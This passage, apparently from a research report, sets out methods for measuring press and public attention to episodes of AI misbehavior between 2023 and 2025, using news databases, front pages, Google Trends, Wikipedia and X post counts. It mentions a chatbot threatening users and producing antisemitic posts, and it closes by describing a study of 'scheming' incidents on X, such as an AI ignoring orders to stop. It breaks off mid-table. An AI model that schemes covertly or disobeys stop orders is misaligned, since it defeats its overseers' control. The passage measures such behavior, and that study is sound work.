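An article must contain at least one term from each set of parentheses. The last line of the query limits results to articles originally written in English. Without it, an English search term also matches machine translations from 65 languages, according to the GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts*. The seven-day window starts on the day Microsoft responded to the strange conversations. If users had already made those conversations public, the window should start earlier.

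Sydney is also a city, so searching for that word alone would return unrelated articles about the city. The query therefore also requires the name of Microsoft or OpenAI. An article about Microsoft's office in Sydney would still match, but the third group of terms removes most articles like that. It also removes some relevant articles, such as one that describes the chatbot declaring its love for a reporter without using any of the four words. Each added condition tends to raise precision and lower recall.

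The balance between finding every relevant article and excluding irrelevant ones differs from one episode to the next. In July 2025 an analyst could find articles about Grok by searching for "MechaHitler", a word with hardly any other meaning. Almost every match would be relevant, but the search would miss articles that mentioned only Grok's antisemitic posts. A broad query for Bing and a narrow one for Grok would make attention appear to fall even if both episodes had received the same coverage.

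Later articles also mention old episodes in passing. A story about Grok may mention Sydney in one sentence, and a profile of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, may mention Grok's posts in its final paragraph. A short window keeps later articles out of the Bing count, but it can't remove passing mentions published that week. These probably became more common by 2025, when reporters had more AI failures to cite and more AI stories to cite them in. A GDELT search can require a word to appear several times, as in `repeat3:"grok"`, which excludes many passing mentions but also some short news items. It is better to have a person read each article and count it only if the episode appears in the headline or first three paragraphs. Passing mentions are worth counting separately because they show that reporters still remember an episode.

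The general vocabulary also changes. The 40 search terms in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* came partly from New York Times articles and partly from reports on 529 incidents between January 2017 and June 2023. Terms chosen from older reports will probably miss more of the relevant articles from 2025, when journalists were writing about sycophancy and coding agents. An analyst who searches for AI misbehavior without naming a product should build and test the list on articles from both 2023 and 2025.

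### Retrieving articles and removing copies

GDELT's default graph shows matching articles as a percentage of all the articles that GDELT monitored at that time. If GDELT adds thousands of sports and business pages, the percentage falls even if every newspaper covers AI as before. The raw mode returns the number of matches and the total number of monitored articles separately, and an analyst should save both.

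An analyst also needs a list of links to read the articles, but GDELT returns at most 250 per search. By default, it ranks them partly by the outlet's popularity, so the first 250 are not a random sample. The analyst can divide the week into days or hours until every search returns fewer than 250 links, then combine the lists.

The combined list will contain duplicates. Ryazanov and colleagues retrieved 15,539 articles and removed 4,827 (31%) as complete or near-complete duplicates. They had searched the same sites with several related keywords, and outlets often republished an article with small changes, such as a new headline. Their panel also included MSN, which republishes other outlets' work. By contrast, *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* removed 79 duplicates and kept 22,230 articles. So the number of duplicates depends heavily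 on the panel and the search method, which is another reason to keep both the same every year.

Comparing web addresses removes only the simplest duplicates, since a reprint in another newspaper has its own address. Comparing headlines fails when editors rewrite them. Klimin compared the articles' texts with SimHash, which turns each article into a 64-digit string of ones and zeros. Similar articles produce similar strings, so Klimin treated two articles as near duplicates if their strings differed in at most three places. SimHash requires the full text, which Media Cloud does not release, so Media Cloud users have to download the articles from the publishers.

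Many copies come from syndication, in which one organization writes an article and others publish it. A news agency may send a story about Grok to hundreds of newspapers, and a newspaper chain may run one article on all its sites. Counting distinct stories shows how often journalists decided to write about the episode, while counting copies shows how widely the stories were available to readers and also reflects editors' decisions to run them.

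The number of published articles can fall even if the number of distinct stories does not. Suppose an episode in 2023 led to 40 distinct stories, each published in an average of five copies, for 200 articles in total. A comparable episode in 2025 also led to 40 stories, but with an average of three copies each, for 120 articles. Journalists wrote as many stories as before, but the number of published articles fell by 40%. Editors may have become less interested in agency stories about AI, which would fit the claim of habituation, but some newspapers may also have closed or canceled their agency subscriptions. To distinguish these explanations, the analyst can check whether agency stories on other subjects, such as floods, also appeared in fewer newspapers.

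### Reading a sample and correcting the count

Removing duplicates still leaves irrelevant articles in the list. Ryazanov and colleagues had 10,580 English-language articles left at this point. In 4,525 of them (43%), AI appeared elsewhere on the page but not in the article itself. Precision was therefore at most 57%, even if an article only had to mention AI or ChatGPT to count as relevant.

An analyst estimates precision for an episode by reading a random sample of articles from the list. If 180 of 200 articles are about the episode, the estimate is 0.9. Whoever reads the articles should not know what result would support the claim, and a second person should read some of the same articles to check whether the two agree.

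Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on articles the search did not find. One method is to use a licensed archive to check everything that several typical outlets from the panel published during the window. If this produces 120 articles about the episode and the original search found 72 of them, recall is 72 ÷ 120 = 0.6. Of the 48 missed articles, a better query can recover those that used different words, but not those the database never collected.

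The corrected number of articles is

true count = retrieved × precision ÷ recall.

Multiplying the number of articles on the list by precision gives the number that are relevant. Dividing that result by recall adds the relevant articles that the search missed. The following example uses invented figures and assumes one episode in each year.

| Episode | Retrieved | Precision | Recall | Calculation | Corrected count |
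|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1,000 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 | 750 |

The 2023 and 2025 searches returned the same number of articles, even though coverage fell by half. The 2023 query was too narrow and missed many relevant articles, while the 2025 query was broader and picked up many passing mentions. If the analyst had used the broad query in 2023 and the narrow one in 2025, equal counts would have hidden a doubling of coverage.

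The corrected figures are estimates. If the recall of 0.6 comes from 120 articles, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.51 to 0.69, which gives between 1,310 and 1,760 articles for 2023. A similar check for 2025 gives between 690 and 820. These ranges account only for sampling error in recall, but they are far enough apart to make the decline convincing. A 10% difference between the years would not be convincing without much larger samples.

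Analysts who count articles years later also find that many have disappeared. The GDELT Project's *The Incredibly Short Lifespan of an Online News Article* estimated that between 7% and 14% were gone after two months. In October 2026, Klimin tried to download 577,221 English-language articles that GDELT had recorded and got usable text for 34% of those from 2023 and 43% of those from 2025. If precision is really 0.9 in both years but the analyst counts every unreadable article as irrelevant, measured precision would be 0.31 for 2023 and 0.39 for 2025. The corrected count for 2023 would then be about a fifth too low relative to 2025, enough to hide a real decline. Analysts should search for archived copies and leave articles that are still unreadable out of the precision estimate.

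Paywalls cause a similar problem. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* reports downloading only 31,252 of its 178,172 target articles, because the others were missing or required a subscription or registration. A precision estimate from free articles may be wrong for subscription newspapers, so an analyst should check some of their articles in a licensed archive.

### Articles written by AI

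By 2025, AI was writing some newspaper articles. Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They started with a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those with a working RSS feed. They downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each about twice a week and ran every article through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI writing. Pangram labeled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of about 9%.

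The result depends on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram, which two of the study's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, developed. Its reported false positive rate on news is 0.001%, or one human-written article in 100,000. To check Pangram's labels, the researchers ran 1,000 of the articles through a competing detector, GPTZero. GPTZero's labels matched 98.4% of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4% of its AI labels. The researchers attribute the gap mostly to articles that mix human and AI writing. The 9% total could therefore be somewhat too high, but AI writing was clearly common in American newspapers by that summer.

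For counts of AI episodes, AI use by article subject and newspaper size matters more than the average rate. AI use was higher in science and technology articles, at 16.1%. Among newspapers with a known circulation, it was 9.3% at those below 100,000 copies and 1.7% at those above. The main sample covers a single summer, so it can't show how much AI writing had grown since 2023. But in opinion pieces from the three national newspapers, the share containing AI writing rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

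AI-generated text could inflate the counts for later years. A small website can now have a chatbot rewrite another outlet's story about Grok in seconds, and the new wording may be different enough to escape a test for near duplicates. Suppose 16.1% of the articles about an episode in 2025 were AI-assisted, the same share as in science and technology news generally. If none of those articles would have existed without AI, only 839 of every 1,000 would remain, and a 16% decline since 2023 could look like no change. If reporters only used AI to polish articles they would have written anyway, the count is not inflated. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, and it should be less than 2% in a panel limited to newspapers with a circulation above 100,000.

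## Front-page and homepage placement

A news website can publish as many articles about an AI episode as its reporters write, but a front page has room for only a few stories. A place there shows that editors ranked the story above most of the day's other news, which article counts don't capture. *PageOneX* (Costanza-Chock and Rey-Mazón, 2016) reproduces figures on New York Times coverage of the murders of two clergymen. The newspaper ran 78 articles about the Polish priest Jerzy Popieluszko, ten of them on the front page, and 16 about Archbishop Oscar Romero of El Salvador, four on the front page. Popieluszko received almost five times as many articles but only two and a half times as many front-page stories.

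Across many subjects, front-page coverage usually rises and falls with coverage in the whole paper. In research on the Times that Costanza-Chock and Rey-Mazón cite, the correlation between the two was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. But front-page placement depends more directly than total coverage on what else happened that day. Spanish front pages covered the 2011 Japanese tsunami heavily for about a week, then dropped it almost entirely when the United Nations authorized military action in Libya. A story about AI misbehavior can miss the front page for the same reason, so a comparison between years has to allow for competing news.

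### Page one in print

The simplest record for print has one entry per newspaper per day: "yes" if page one has a story mainly about the episode, "no" if not, and "missing" if the analyst can't find the page. Licensed archives usually give page numbers. The New York Times also has an Archive API, which programs can query for its data. According to API Evangelist's *The New York Times Archive API*, it returns all the articles from any month since 1851, with the same fields as the paper's article search. rOpenGov (2019), which documents a program for using that search, lists the print page among the fields. A page number of 1 can also mean the first page of another section, such as Business, so the analyst should check each match against an image of the front page.

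Page-one counts avoid some of the faults in the Times's Archive API data. *Below the Fold*, a dashboard built on that API, notes that the Times indexed The Ezra Klein Show, a podcast, as short descriptions through 2023 and as full transcripts from 2024. The change inflates word counts for 2024 but doesn't affect page-one counts. An analyst can also check these counts against the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. Components' *10,700 articles from the front page of the Times* used it to collect page-one articles from 2018.

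The coding rule also has to cover small items. After the No Kings protests of October 2025, which organizers said drew close to seven million people, the Times put two small pictures in the lower half of its front page, with a pointer to a story on page A23. *Did the No Kings Protests Get Enough Attention?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes the criticism that followed. The protests made page one if the rule counts pointers, but not if it requires the article to start there. The Times had displayed its coverage prominently on its homepage, and its spokesperson called judging a story by print alone "partial and outdated". An analyst should therefore code print and homepage separately. The window for print should open a day after the one for homepages, because an article that appears online on Thursday morning reaches the printed paper on Friday at the earliest.

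Front-page stories about AI may also decline because the front page carries fewer stories overall. Boydstun (2025), in *New York Times Front Page*, lists 31,034 front-page stories from 1996 to 2006, or 7.7 a day. *Warped Front Pages* found 408 in the Times between 1 September and 8 November 2022, or 5.9 a day. The two projects may have treated short items differently, but if the figures are comparable, a story that editors ranked seventh would usually have made the front page in the first period and missed it in the second. The analyst should therefore count all front-page stories in 2023 and 2025, not only those about AI.

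Researchers can also measure how much of the page a story occupies. PageOneX, free software built by Costanza-Chock and Rey-Mazón, downloads images of front pages and lets coders draw rectangles around the relevant stories. It then calculates the rectangles' share of the page, which makes a tabloid comparable with a larger newspaper. If a page is missing, the software leaves a gap and calculates the percentage from the remaining pages instead of recording a zero. The measure is sensitive to the size of pictures. *What Is News?* (2017) examines how front pages came to have fewer articles and larger photographs, a change that can increase a story's share of the page even if editors consider it no more important.

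### Position on the homepage

Homepages change throughout the day, so the unit of analysis is one outlet's homepage at a set time. An analyst can copy the procedure in *On Metrics-Driven Homepages* (Zamith, 2016), which used software to save the homepages of 14 American newspapers every 15 minutes from 18 October to 20 December 2014. The software identified the five most prominent spots on each page, reading from left to right and top to bottom but giving priority to large pictures and headlines. It recorded the main story in each spot and ignored related links underneath. Zamith discarded three days around the midterm elections and checked some of the results by hand.

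The software identified stories by web address, so it did not count a story again when its headline changed. This matters because the Times tries out different headlines for the same article, as *Tracking the front page of the New York Times* (2021) describes.

A reasonable compromise is to count an episode as reaching a homepage if an article mainly about it holds one of the top five spots in at least one snapshot during the window. *How news orgs manage their home pages* reports that only about 2% of articles from a group of publishers reached the lead position in 2017, so requiring the lead would leave very few AI episodes to compare.

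In *Spatial Layouts in News Homepages Capture Human Preferences*, Spangher, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably software can read homepage layouts. Their program correctly outlined about 96% of articles on the cleanest tenth of homepages and 90% on the most difficult tenth. They also showed a former Times journalist 100 pairs of Times articles and asked which article in each pair was more important. The layout suggested the same order as the journalist in more than 80% of pairs. Two more journalists judged the same pairs, and agreement among the three was moderate, with a kappa of 0.6. Since even professionals disagree about which of two articles matters more, a move from second to third place means little. Whether a story reached the top five is probably a more reliable measure.

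Homepage placement measures press attention but is a poor guide to what the public reads. Zamith found that at the median newspaper, only a third of the stories that reached a top spot ever appeared among the five most viewed, and 22% did so before leaving the top spots. Zamith also noted that readers were increasingly arriving through social media and aggregators, but that newspapers still used their homepages to communicate their priorities. As a result, fewer people see a top story, but its placement still shows how editors ranked it.

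The collection that Spangher and colleagues used holds 363,340 snapshots of 3,489 homepages from 2019 to 2024. The project saves each page twice a day, but the collection averages only about 104 snapshots per homepage, or 52 days' worth, so many outlets must be missing for most of the period. For 2025, an analyst can use homepages.news, the public archive behind the collection, which saves screenshots and lists of links from hundreds of homepages every day.

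Even two snapshots a day miss many stories. Zamith's data contain 29,465 stories and 684,931 rows. If each row is one story in one snapshot, the average story spent just under six hours in a top spot or on the most-viewed list. Snapshots 12 hours apart would catch a six-hour stay only half the time. If an archive saved a homepage twice a day in 2023 and eight times a day in 2025, it would catch more short stays in 2025, which could hide a real decline. Using snapshots from the same hours in both years would avoid this problem. The choice of hours could also affect the results, since research cited in Zamith (2017) suggests that news sites may show more hard news in the evening than in the morning.

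**Redesigns and personalization.** A redesign can put a video where the second story used to be, so the analyst needs to map the top five spots separately for each layout. Spangher and colleagues point out that some areas, such as "Latest News" feeds, list articles by time, and the analyst should leave these out because no editor ranked them. Some sites also adapt the page to each reader, while an archive saves only the version the site sent it. If an outlet began personalizing its top spots between 2023 and 2025, the analyst should drop it from the panel or use only the spots that look the same to every reader.

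### Broadcast minutes and aggregator rank

For television, the unit is a news segment and its length. *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025*, by the advocacy group Media Matters, counted 201 segments on ABC, CBS and NBC totaling 8 hours and 25 minutes, 35% less than in 2024. An analyst could count coverage of AI episodes the same way, including a segment's minutes only if the episode is its main subject.

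Finding the television segments is harder. *TV News Policy Agenda Data* (Uscinski, 2025) contains more than 65,000 television news stories sorted by topic, but they end in 2010. For later years, an analyst can search closed captions. CJR did this for a study of cable news, using GDELT's Television Explorer and recordings from the Internet Archive. Captions can misspell unusual names such as Grok, and a caption search doesn't measure how long a segment lasts, so someone still has to watch the matching segments and time them.

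Technology news aggregators collect links to other outlets' stories and rank them. On Techmeme, for example, a study could treat a group of articles about the same story as one unit and record its highest position within three days of the episode's start. The record has gaps wherever no archive saved the page, and a change in the ranking method can move stories up or down. A high rank on Techmeme shows interest within the technology industry, which may persist after general newspapers have stopped covering the story. If users choose the ranking, as they did on Digg, it measures public rather than press attention.

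### Published data on AI

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often episodes of AI misbehavior reached front pages or top homepage spots between 2023 and 2025. The nearest figures count television mentions of companies and products. CJR found that stations began to air stories about chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft almost daily in early 2023. CNBC, a business channel, aired the most, and cable news channels aired fewer. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reports that OpenAI had largely disappeared from television news by April 2024. The GDELT Project's undated post *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels* describes steady coverage on business channels and little elsewhere.

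These figures are weak evidence about habituation. They combine failures with product launches, investments and other OpenAI news. Of the seven famous episodes, only GPT-4o's flattery involved a product that OpenAI itself offered to the public. Counting mentions of OpenAI would miss most segments about Gemini's pictures or Grok's posts.

### The chance of reaching the front page

A single newspaper is a poor basis for comparing years because newspapers promote their own exclusives and favor stories with local ties. The Times had more reason than its competitors to feature its columnist's conversation with Bing. When Pew Research Center found that mid-sized newspapers had devoted 12% of their front-page coverage to the 2008 elections, it attributed much of this to the Albuquerque Journal, the hometown paper of the candidate Bill Richardson. A San Francisco newspaper may likewise give extra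 space to nearby AI companies.

Requiring several outlets to feature the episode reduces both problems. The analyst chooses a panel of *n* outlets and a threshold *k* before looking at any front pages. An episode counts as a front-page episode if at least *k* of the *n* outlets put it on page one within three days. The estimated probability for a year is then

*p* = front-page episodes ÷ all episodes that year.

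With *n* = 10 and *k* = 3, an exclusive that made one front page does not count. It would count if *k* were 1, but setting *k* to 8 might exclude every episode in both years.

Suppose 6 of 12 episodes passed this test in 2023 and 4 of 14 did in 2025. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each year, calculated with Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the standard formula.

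| Year (invented figures) | Episodes | On at least 3 of 10 front pages | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2025 | 14 | 4 | 29% | 12% to 55% |

The share fell by 21 percentage points. Newcombe's method turns the two intervals into one for the difference, using the distance from each share to the ends of its interval:

lower end = −0.214 − √[(0.286 − 0.117)² + (0.746 − 0.500)²] = −0.51

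upper end = −0.214 + √[(0.546 − 0.286)² + (0.500 − 0.254)²] = +0.14

The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 51 percentage points to a rise of 14. Chance alone could easily produce the observed gap. If the ten front-page episodes were scattered at random among the 26, at least six would land in 2023 about 24% of the time. The figures do not establish whether episodes became less likely to reach the front page, because the interval includes both no change and a drop from 50% to 25%.

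Adding more newspapers would not solve the problem, because the sample would still be 26 episodes, too few to detect anything but a very large change. Research reviewed by Costanza-Chock and Rey-Mazón shows that large newspapers influence what smaller ones and television cover, so ten front pages about the same episode are not ten independent observations.

The threshold also discards information, because an episode on nine front pages counts the same as one on three. Analysts should publish the number of front pages for every episode, along with the number of outlets they could check.

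## Search interest and social media volume

Article counts and front pages show what editors thought of an AI episode. An analyst can look at what people searched for, read and posted to learn how the public reacted. Private companies hold most of these records, and several of them closed the free services that researchers used between 2023 and 2025.

### How Google Trends makes its numbers

Google Trends is a free website that graphs how interest in a search term rises and falls. It does not show how many people searched. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the number that match the term by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results to run from 0 to 100. As Google News Initiative's *Google Trends understanding the data* explains, the highest point on each graph becomes 100. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025)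 gives the formula as

index = 100 × (*k* ÷ *n*) ÷ (*K* ÷ *N*).

Here *k* of the *n* searches sampled on a given day match the term, and *K* of *N* match on the day with the highest share.

| Day (invented figures) | Matching searches | All sampled searches | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 100,000 | 0.02% | 10 |
| Tuesday | 200 | 100,000 | 0.20% | 100 |
| Wednesday | 120 | 120,000 | 0.10% | 50 |

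Between Tuesday and Wednesday, matching searches fell by 40%, but the index fell by 50% because people searched more for other things. The same can happen over several years. If people use Google for more everyday errands, the index for an AI episode will be lower in 2025 than in 2023 even if just as many people looked it up.

Google Trends ignores repeated searches by one person within a short time, shows terms with few searches as 0, and adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy. A zero therefore doesn't mean nobody searched for an episode, and a small bump may be noise. Trends works best for famous episodes, like the Bing chatbot's threats, and poorly for the minor ones that strongly influence a year's average.

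It is also unclear how well searching reflects public attention in general. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combined American search interest in 20 AI-related terms into one monthly index and compared it with a Pew survey question on whether people had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but the comparison had only three points in time, and two unrelated series of that length would correlate at least that strongly about 60% of the time. Researchers use search interest anyway, partly because it is free and covers every month. For example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* includes searches for "deepfake" as a control variable in its model of deepfake incidents.

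### Putting separate downloads on one scale

The peak of each graph is set to 100, so values from separate downloads are not comparable. For example, if searches about Bing's threats peaked at 0.2% of all searches and searches about Grok's antisemitic posts peaked at 0.05%, an analyst who downloaded February 2023 for Bing and July 2025 for Grok would get two graphs that both peak at 100. Peak interest would appear unchanged, although it had fallen by three quarters.

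The simplest remedy is to request both terms together for January 2023 to December 2025. Google then scales both lines to the same maximum, so Bing peaks at 100 and Grok at 25. The website accepts only five terms at a time, so comparing all seven famous episodes takes at least two requests that share a reference term. If the reference term peaks at 0.1% of searches, it reaches 50 in the request where Bing reaches 100, and 100 in the request where Grok reaches 50. Bing's peak is then twice the reference term's and Grok's is half of it, so Bing's is again four times as high as Grok's. Every request must cover the same country and the same three years, or the reference term's own rises and falls will distort the comparison.

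Comparing search terms against a single reference term often fails because Google Trends rounds to whole numbers. *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* (West, 2020) compared five Bavarian towns and found that Munich drew so many searches that the least searched-for town, Arnstorf, showed 0 all year. Small nonzero values are also imprecise, since a 2 can stand for anything from 1.5 to 2.5, while a 60 is accurate to within 1%.

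West's free program, Google Trends Anchor Bank, replaces the single reference with a series of terms ranging from obscure to very popular. It compares each term with others of similar popularity and multiplies the ratios. If term A peaks at half the height of B, and B peaks at a third of the height of C, then A peaks at a sixth of the height of C. For a new term, the program searches the series for a term of similar popularity, which took two requests on average in the towns example. Arnstorf was about 0.003% as popular as the search term "facebook".

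In July 2025, Google (2025) announced another solution, a test version of an application programming interface (API) for Trends. Its values stay on the same scale from one request to the next, although they still aren't search counts. Google at first admitted only a limited number of testers. The interface reaches back 1,800 days, so unless Google extends that limit, data for January 2023 will begin to drop out in December 2027.

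Seven-day totals require daily values, but the website shows a three-year graph by week, so an analyst without access to the API has to download shorter, overlapping periods and join them. If the shared days add up to 600 in one download and 400 in the next, the analyst multiplies every value in the second by 1.5. *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* (2020) did this with 974 downloads, each covering 244 days and starting one day after the previous one. Errors can build up with each join, so the analyst should check the result against a single weekly graph that contains both episodes.

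### Search terms, topics and sampling noise

Google Trends users can enter a term (the exact words) or choose a topic (a subject that Google has identified). Google recommends topics because they cover other languages, misspellings and alternative names. In West's example, the topic Munich also includes searches for "München" and the Italian "Monaco di Baviera". Topics also help separate searches for the chatbot Sydney from searches for the city.

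Search topics are usually too broad to isolate an episode. A topic for Grok includes searches by people who wanted to use the chatbot. The analyst can account for this by measuring the excess over normal interest. If daily interest in "Grok" averaged 20 in the two weeks before the episode and the first seven daily values of the episode total 350, the excess is 350 − (7 × 20) = 210. The excess can still include other news. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, in the same week as the antisemitic posts, and Microsoft had introduced the new Bing only days before its threats became famous. Narrow terms such as "MechaHitler" avoid this problem but miss searches that used other words. As with article searches, the breadth has to match across episodes, so the analyst should report a narrow and a broad version for each.

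Results also vary by download date. Google keeps the result of a request for 24 hours, then draws a new sample after midnight UTC, according to *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends*. The differences are small for very popular terms but can be large for others. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) recommends averaging many samples and shows, using searches for "GDP Growth", that these averages agree with each other much better than single downloads do.

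Averaging independent samples divides the random error by the square root of their number, so an error of 10% in one download becomes about 2% after 25 downloads on 25 different days. Downloading the same graph 25 times in one afternoon does not reduce the error. Averaging also cannot correct for a change in Google's method. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends* cites a report that a change in sampling in January 2022 raised measured search volumes. The change came before the first episode here, but it would distort a baseline that started in 2021.

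### When people ask a chatbot instead

Someone who heard about Bing's threats in February 2023 would probably have googled them. By July 2025, someone curious about Grok could ask ChatGPT instead, and Google Trends would not count the question. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, so many people had gained an alternative to searching.

This lowers the index only if questions about AI episodes moved to chatbots faster than other questions did. Let *a* be the fraction of searches about an episode that moved, and *b* the fraction of all searches. The share of searches about the episode is then multiplied by

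(1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*).

If people moved 10% of their questions about AI episodes and 10% of their questions overall from search engines to chatbots, the share of searches about AI episodes wouldn't change. If they moved 30% of their questions about AI episodes but only 10% overall, the share would fall by 22% (0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78), even if they were just as curious about the episodes. It is plausible that people moved a larger fraction of their AI questions, because those who follow AI news are more likely than others to use chatbots.

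An analyst can look for this effect in subjects that interest the same people but involve no AI misbehavior, such as outages of large websites. If search interest per outage fell as much as search interest per AI episode, habituation to AI misbehavior is a poor explanation for the decline. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which write answers to users' questions, are a smaller concern. They run searches internally, but Google Trends excludes those searches, so they don't inflate the figures for later years.

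### Wikipedia page views

The Wikimedia Foundation publishes daily view counts for each Wikipedia article. These counts are absolute and don't depend on views of other articles, so an analyst can download the 2023 and 2025 data separately and compare them directly.

An article's pageviews also depend on Wikipedia's total traffic, which can fall when chatbots and search engines answer questions from its text. Suppose the Bing article received 300,000 more views than usual in the week of the threats, and the Grok article received 240,000 more than usual in July 2025. If visits to the whole English Wikipedia had fallen by 20% in between, an equally interesting episode would be expected to draw 300,000 × 0.8 = 240,000 extra views, so the lower number would not show a decline in interest. This correction assumes that people who follow the news stopped visiting at the same rate as everyone else.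 If the lost visits were mostly from students looking up facts, a 20% correction would be too large.

Volunteers sometimes create an article about an episode several days after it begins, and readers then divide between that page, the page on the product and the page on the company. The analyst should add up the views of all three for every episode. View counts can overstate the number of readers, since one person may open the same article several times.

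### Broken access to social media data

Researchers once studied Twitter, which became X in July 2023, more than any other platform because its data were free. Its academic program let approved researchers read ten million tweets a month at no cost (Oxford Internet Institute, 2023). On 2 February 2023, Twitter announced that free access would end a week later (Hendrix, 2023, *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*). It then delayed the change and introduced paid plans on 29 March. For $100 a month, users could get 10,000 tweets (Gizmodo, 2023). Nieman Lab calculated that this was 0.3% of what researchers could previously collect in a single day, and put the price of the largest plans at $42,000 to $210,000 a month.

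Reddit announced an end to free data access shortly after Twitter did, because Reddit's chief executive did not want to give valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for nothing, according to *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024). Pushshift, an open archive of Reddit posts that many researchers had used, closed to the general public in the same year as Reddit's announcement. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

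| When | Platform | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Twitter | Paid plans replaced free access |
| 2023 | Reddit | Free access ended, and Pushshift closed to the public |
| 2024 | Facebook and Instagram | Meta closed CrowdTangle |

Bing's threats became famous in mid-February 2023, after Twitter announced the change but before it enforced it, so researchers could still collect tweets about Bing in large numbers. Most could no longer do this a year later, when Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong race. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) cites a survey in which 60% of projects based on Twitter had stalled, ended or moved to other platforms. Any difference between 2023 figures from an academic collection and 2025 figures from a plan capped at 10,000 posts would mostly be caused by the cap.

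European law has restored some of the data access that researchers lost. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, but the platforms decide who qualifies. For *Post-Post-API Age*, Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) received 180 survey responses from researchers and interviewed 19. Most of those who had applied for data had heard nothing or been rejected. Searching Google for posts is no substitute, since *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* found that its results give a biased picture of what is on Reddit and Twitter.

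People also changed where they posted. Two rivals to Twitter (now X) opened to the public, Threads in July 2023 and Bluesky in February 2024. Those who moved were not a random sample. If critics of AI companies were more likely to leave X, posts about AI misbehavior would fall faster there than posts about football, even though the critics might be just as interested and posting on Bluesky instead. Counting Bluesky only in 2025 creates the opposite error, because it adds posts from a platform that few people could use in early 2023.

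A raw count therefore combines at least three things:

collected posts = active users × posts per user about the episode × share of posts collected.

Suppose that posts per user stay the same, but the platform loses 20% of its active users and the share of posts that the analyst can collect falls from 90% to 50%. The number of collected posts falls to 0.8 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.44 of its earlier value, a 56% drop, although users are as interested as before.

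### A cheap way to count posts on X

X now sells a service that avoids part of this problem. It returns the number of public posts that match a query, without the posts themselves, for any period since 2006. Access to it has changed repeatedly. Twitter's *GET /2/tweets/counts/all* limited it to approved academics, and X's *API reference* later limited it to customers on the two most expensive plans. Now anyone who pays by use can request full-archive counts, according to X, and a request costs one cent. A seven-day count for each of the seven famous episodes would cost seven cents. For Grok, the query could be:

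```
(mechahitler OR (grok (antisemitic OR hitler)))
lang:en -is:retweet -from:grok
```

The second line limits results to English and excludes simple reposts and posts by Grok itself. Grok answers people publicly on X, so its own posts would otherwise count as public attention to its behavior.

Running the 2023 and 2025 queries on the same day with the same tool avoids the break in access, but old posts will still be missing. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) warns that the same analysis can give substantially different results at different times because users delete posts, platforms remove them and new posts arrive late. By December 2026, a post about Bing has had almost four years to disappear, and a post about Grok less than a year and a half. This makes the 2023 count too low relative to the 2025 count and could hide a decline. Comparing the results with collections saved in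 February 2023 would show how many of the original posts remain.

The counts also need to be checked for precision. At half a cent per post, reading 200 matching posts costs a dollar per episode, and the analyst can then correct the total in the same way as for news articles.

### Posts, authors, views and automated accounts

Even a complete count of posts doesn't show how many people cared about an episode. The invented figures below describe two episodes with the same number of posts.

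| Measure (invented figures) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Distinct authors | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Posts per author | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Views | 50 million | 80 million |

Half as many people wrote about the 2025 episode, but each wrote twice as often. That would fit most of the public losing interest while a small group became more alarmed. Views also rose, which could mean that more people wanted to read about the episode, or only that the platform's ranking system placed the posts in more feeds. The number of authors is usually the best guide to how widely a reaction spread, but counting them costs more because X's one-cent service returns only the total number of posts. Buying all 100,000 posts to identify their authors would cost $500.

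Some social media accounts are automated and can repeat a story thousands of times, now with wording varied by language models. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) notes that researchers can't reliably test their detection methods without current data from X, and that existing results are likely to become less relevant as the platform changes. If a detector trained on accounts from 2022 misses a larger share of automated accounts in 2025, the later count will be inflated. An analyst can reduce this error by counting only accounts that existed well before the episode, or by counting each account once.

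### Counting incidents on X

The largest published count of AI misbehavior on social media is in *Scheming in the wild*, by Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They studied conversations with AI systems that users had shared on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behavior such as ignoring a direct order to stop.

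The researchers first collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A fast, cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful cases, then removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the strength of the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher, which required a screenshot or transcript more plausibly explained by scheming-related behavior than by an ordinary error.

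| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
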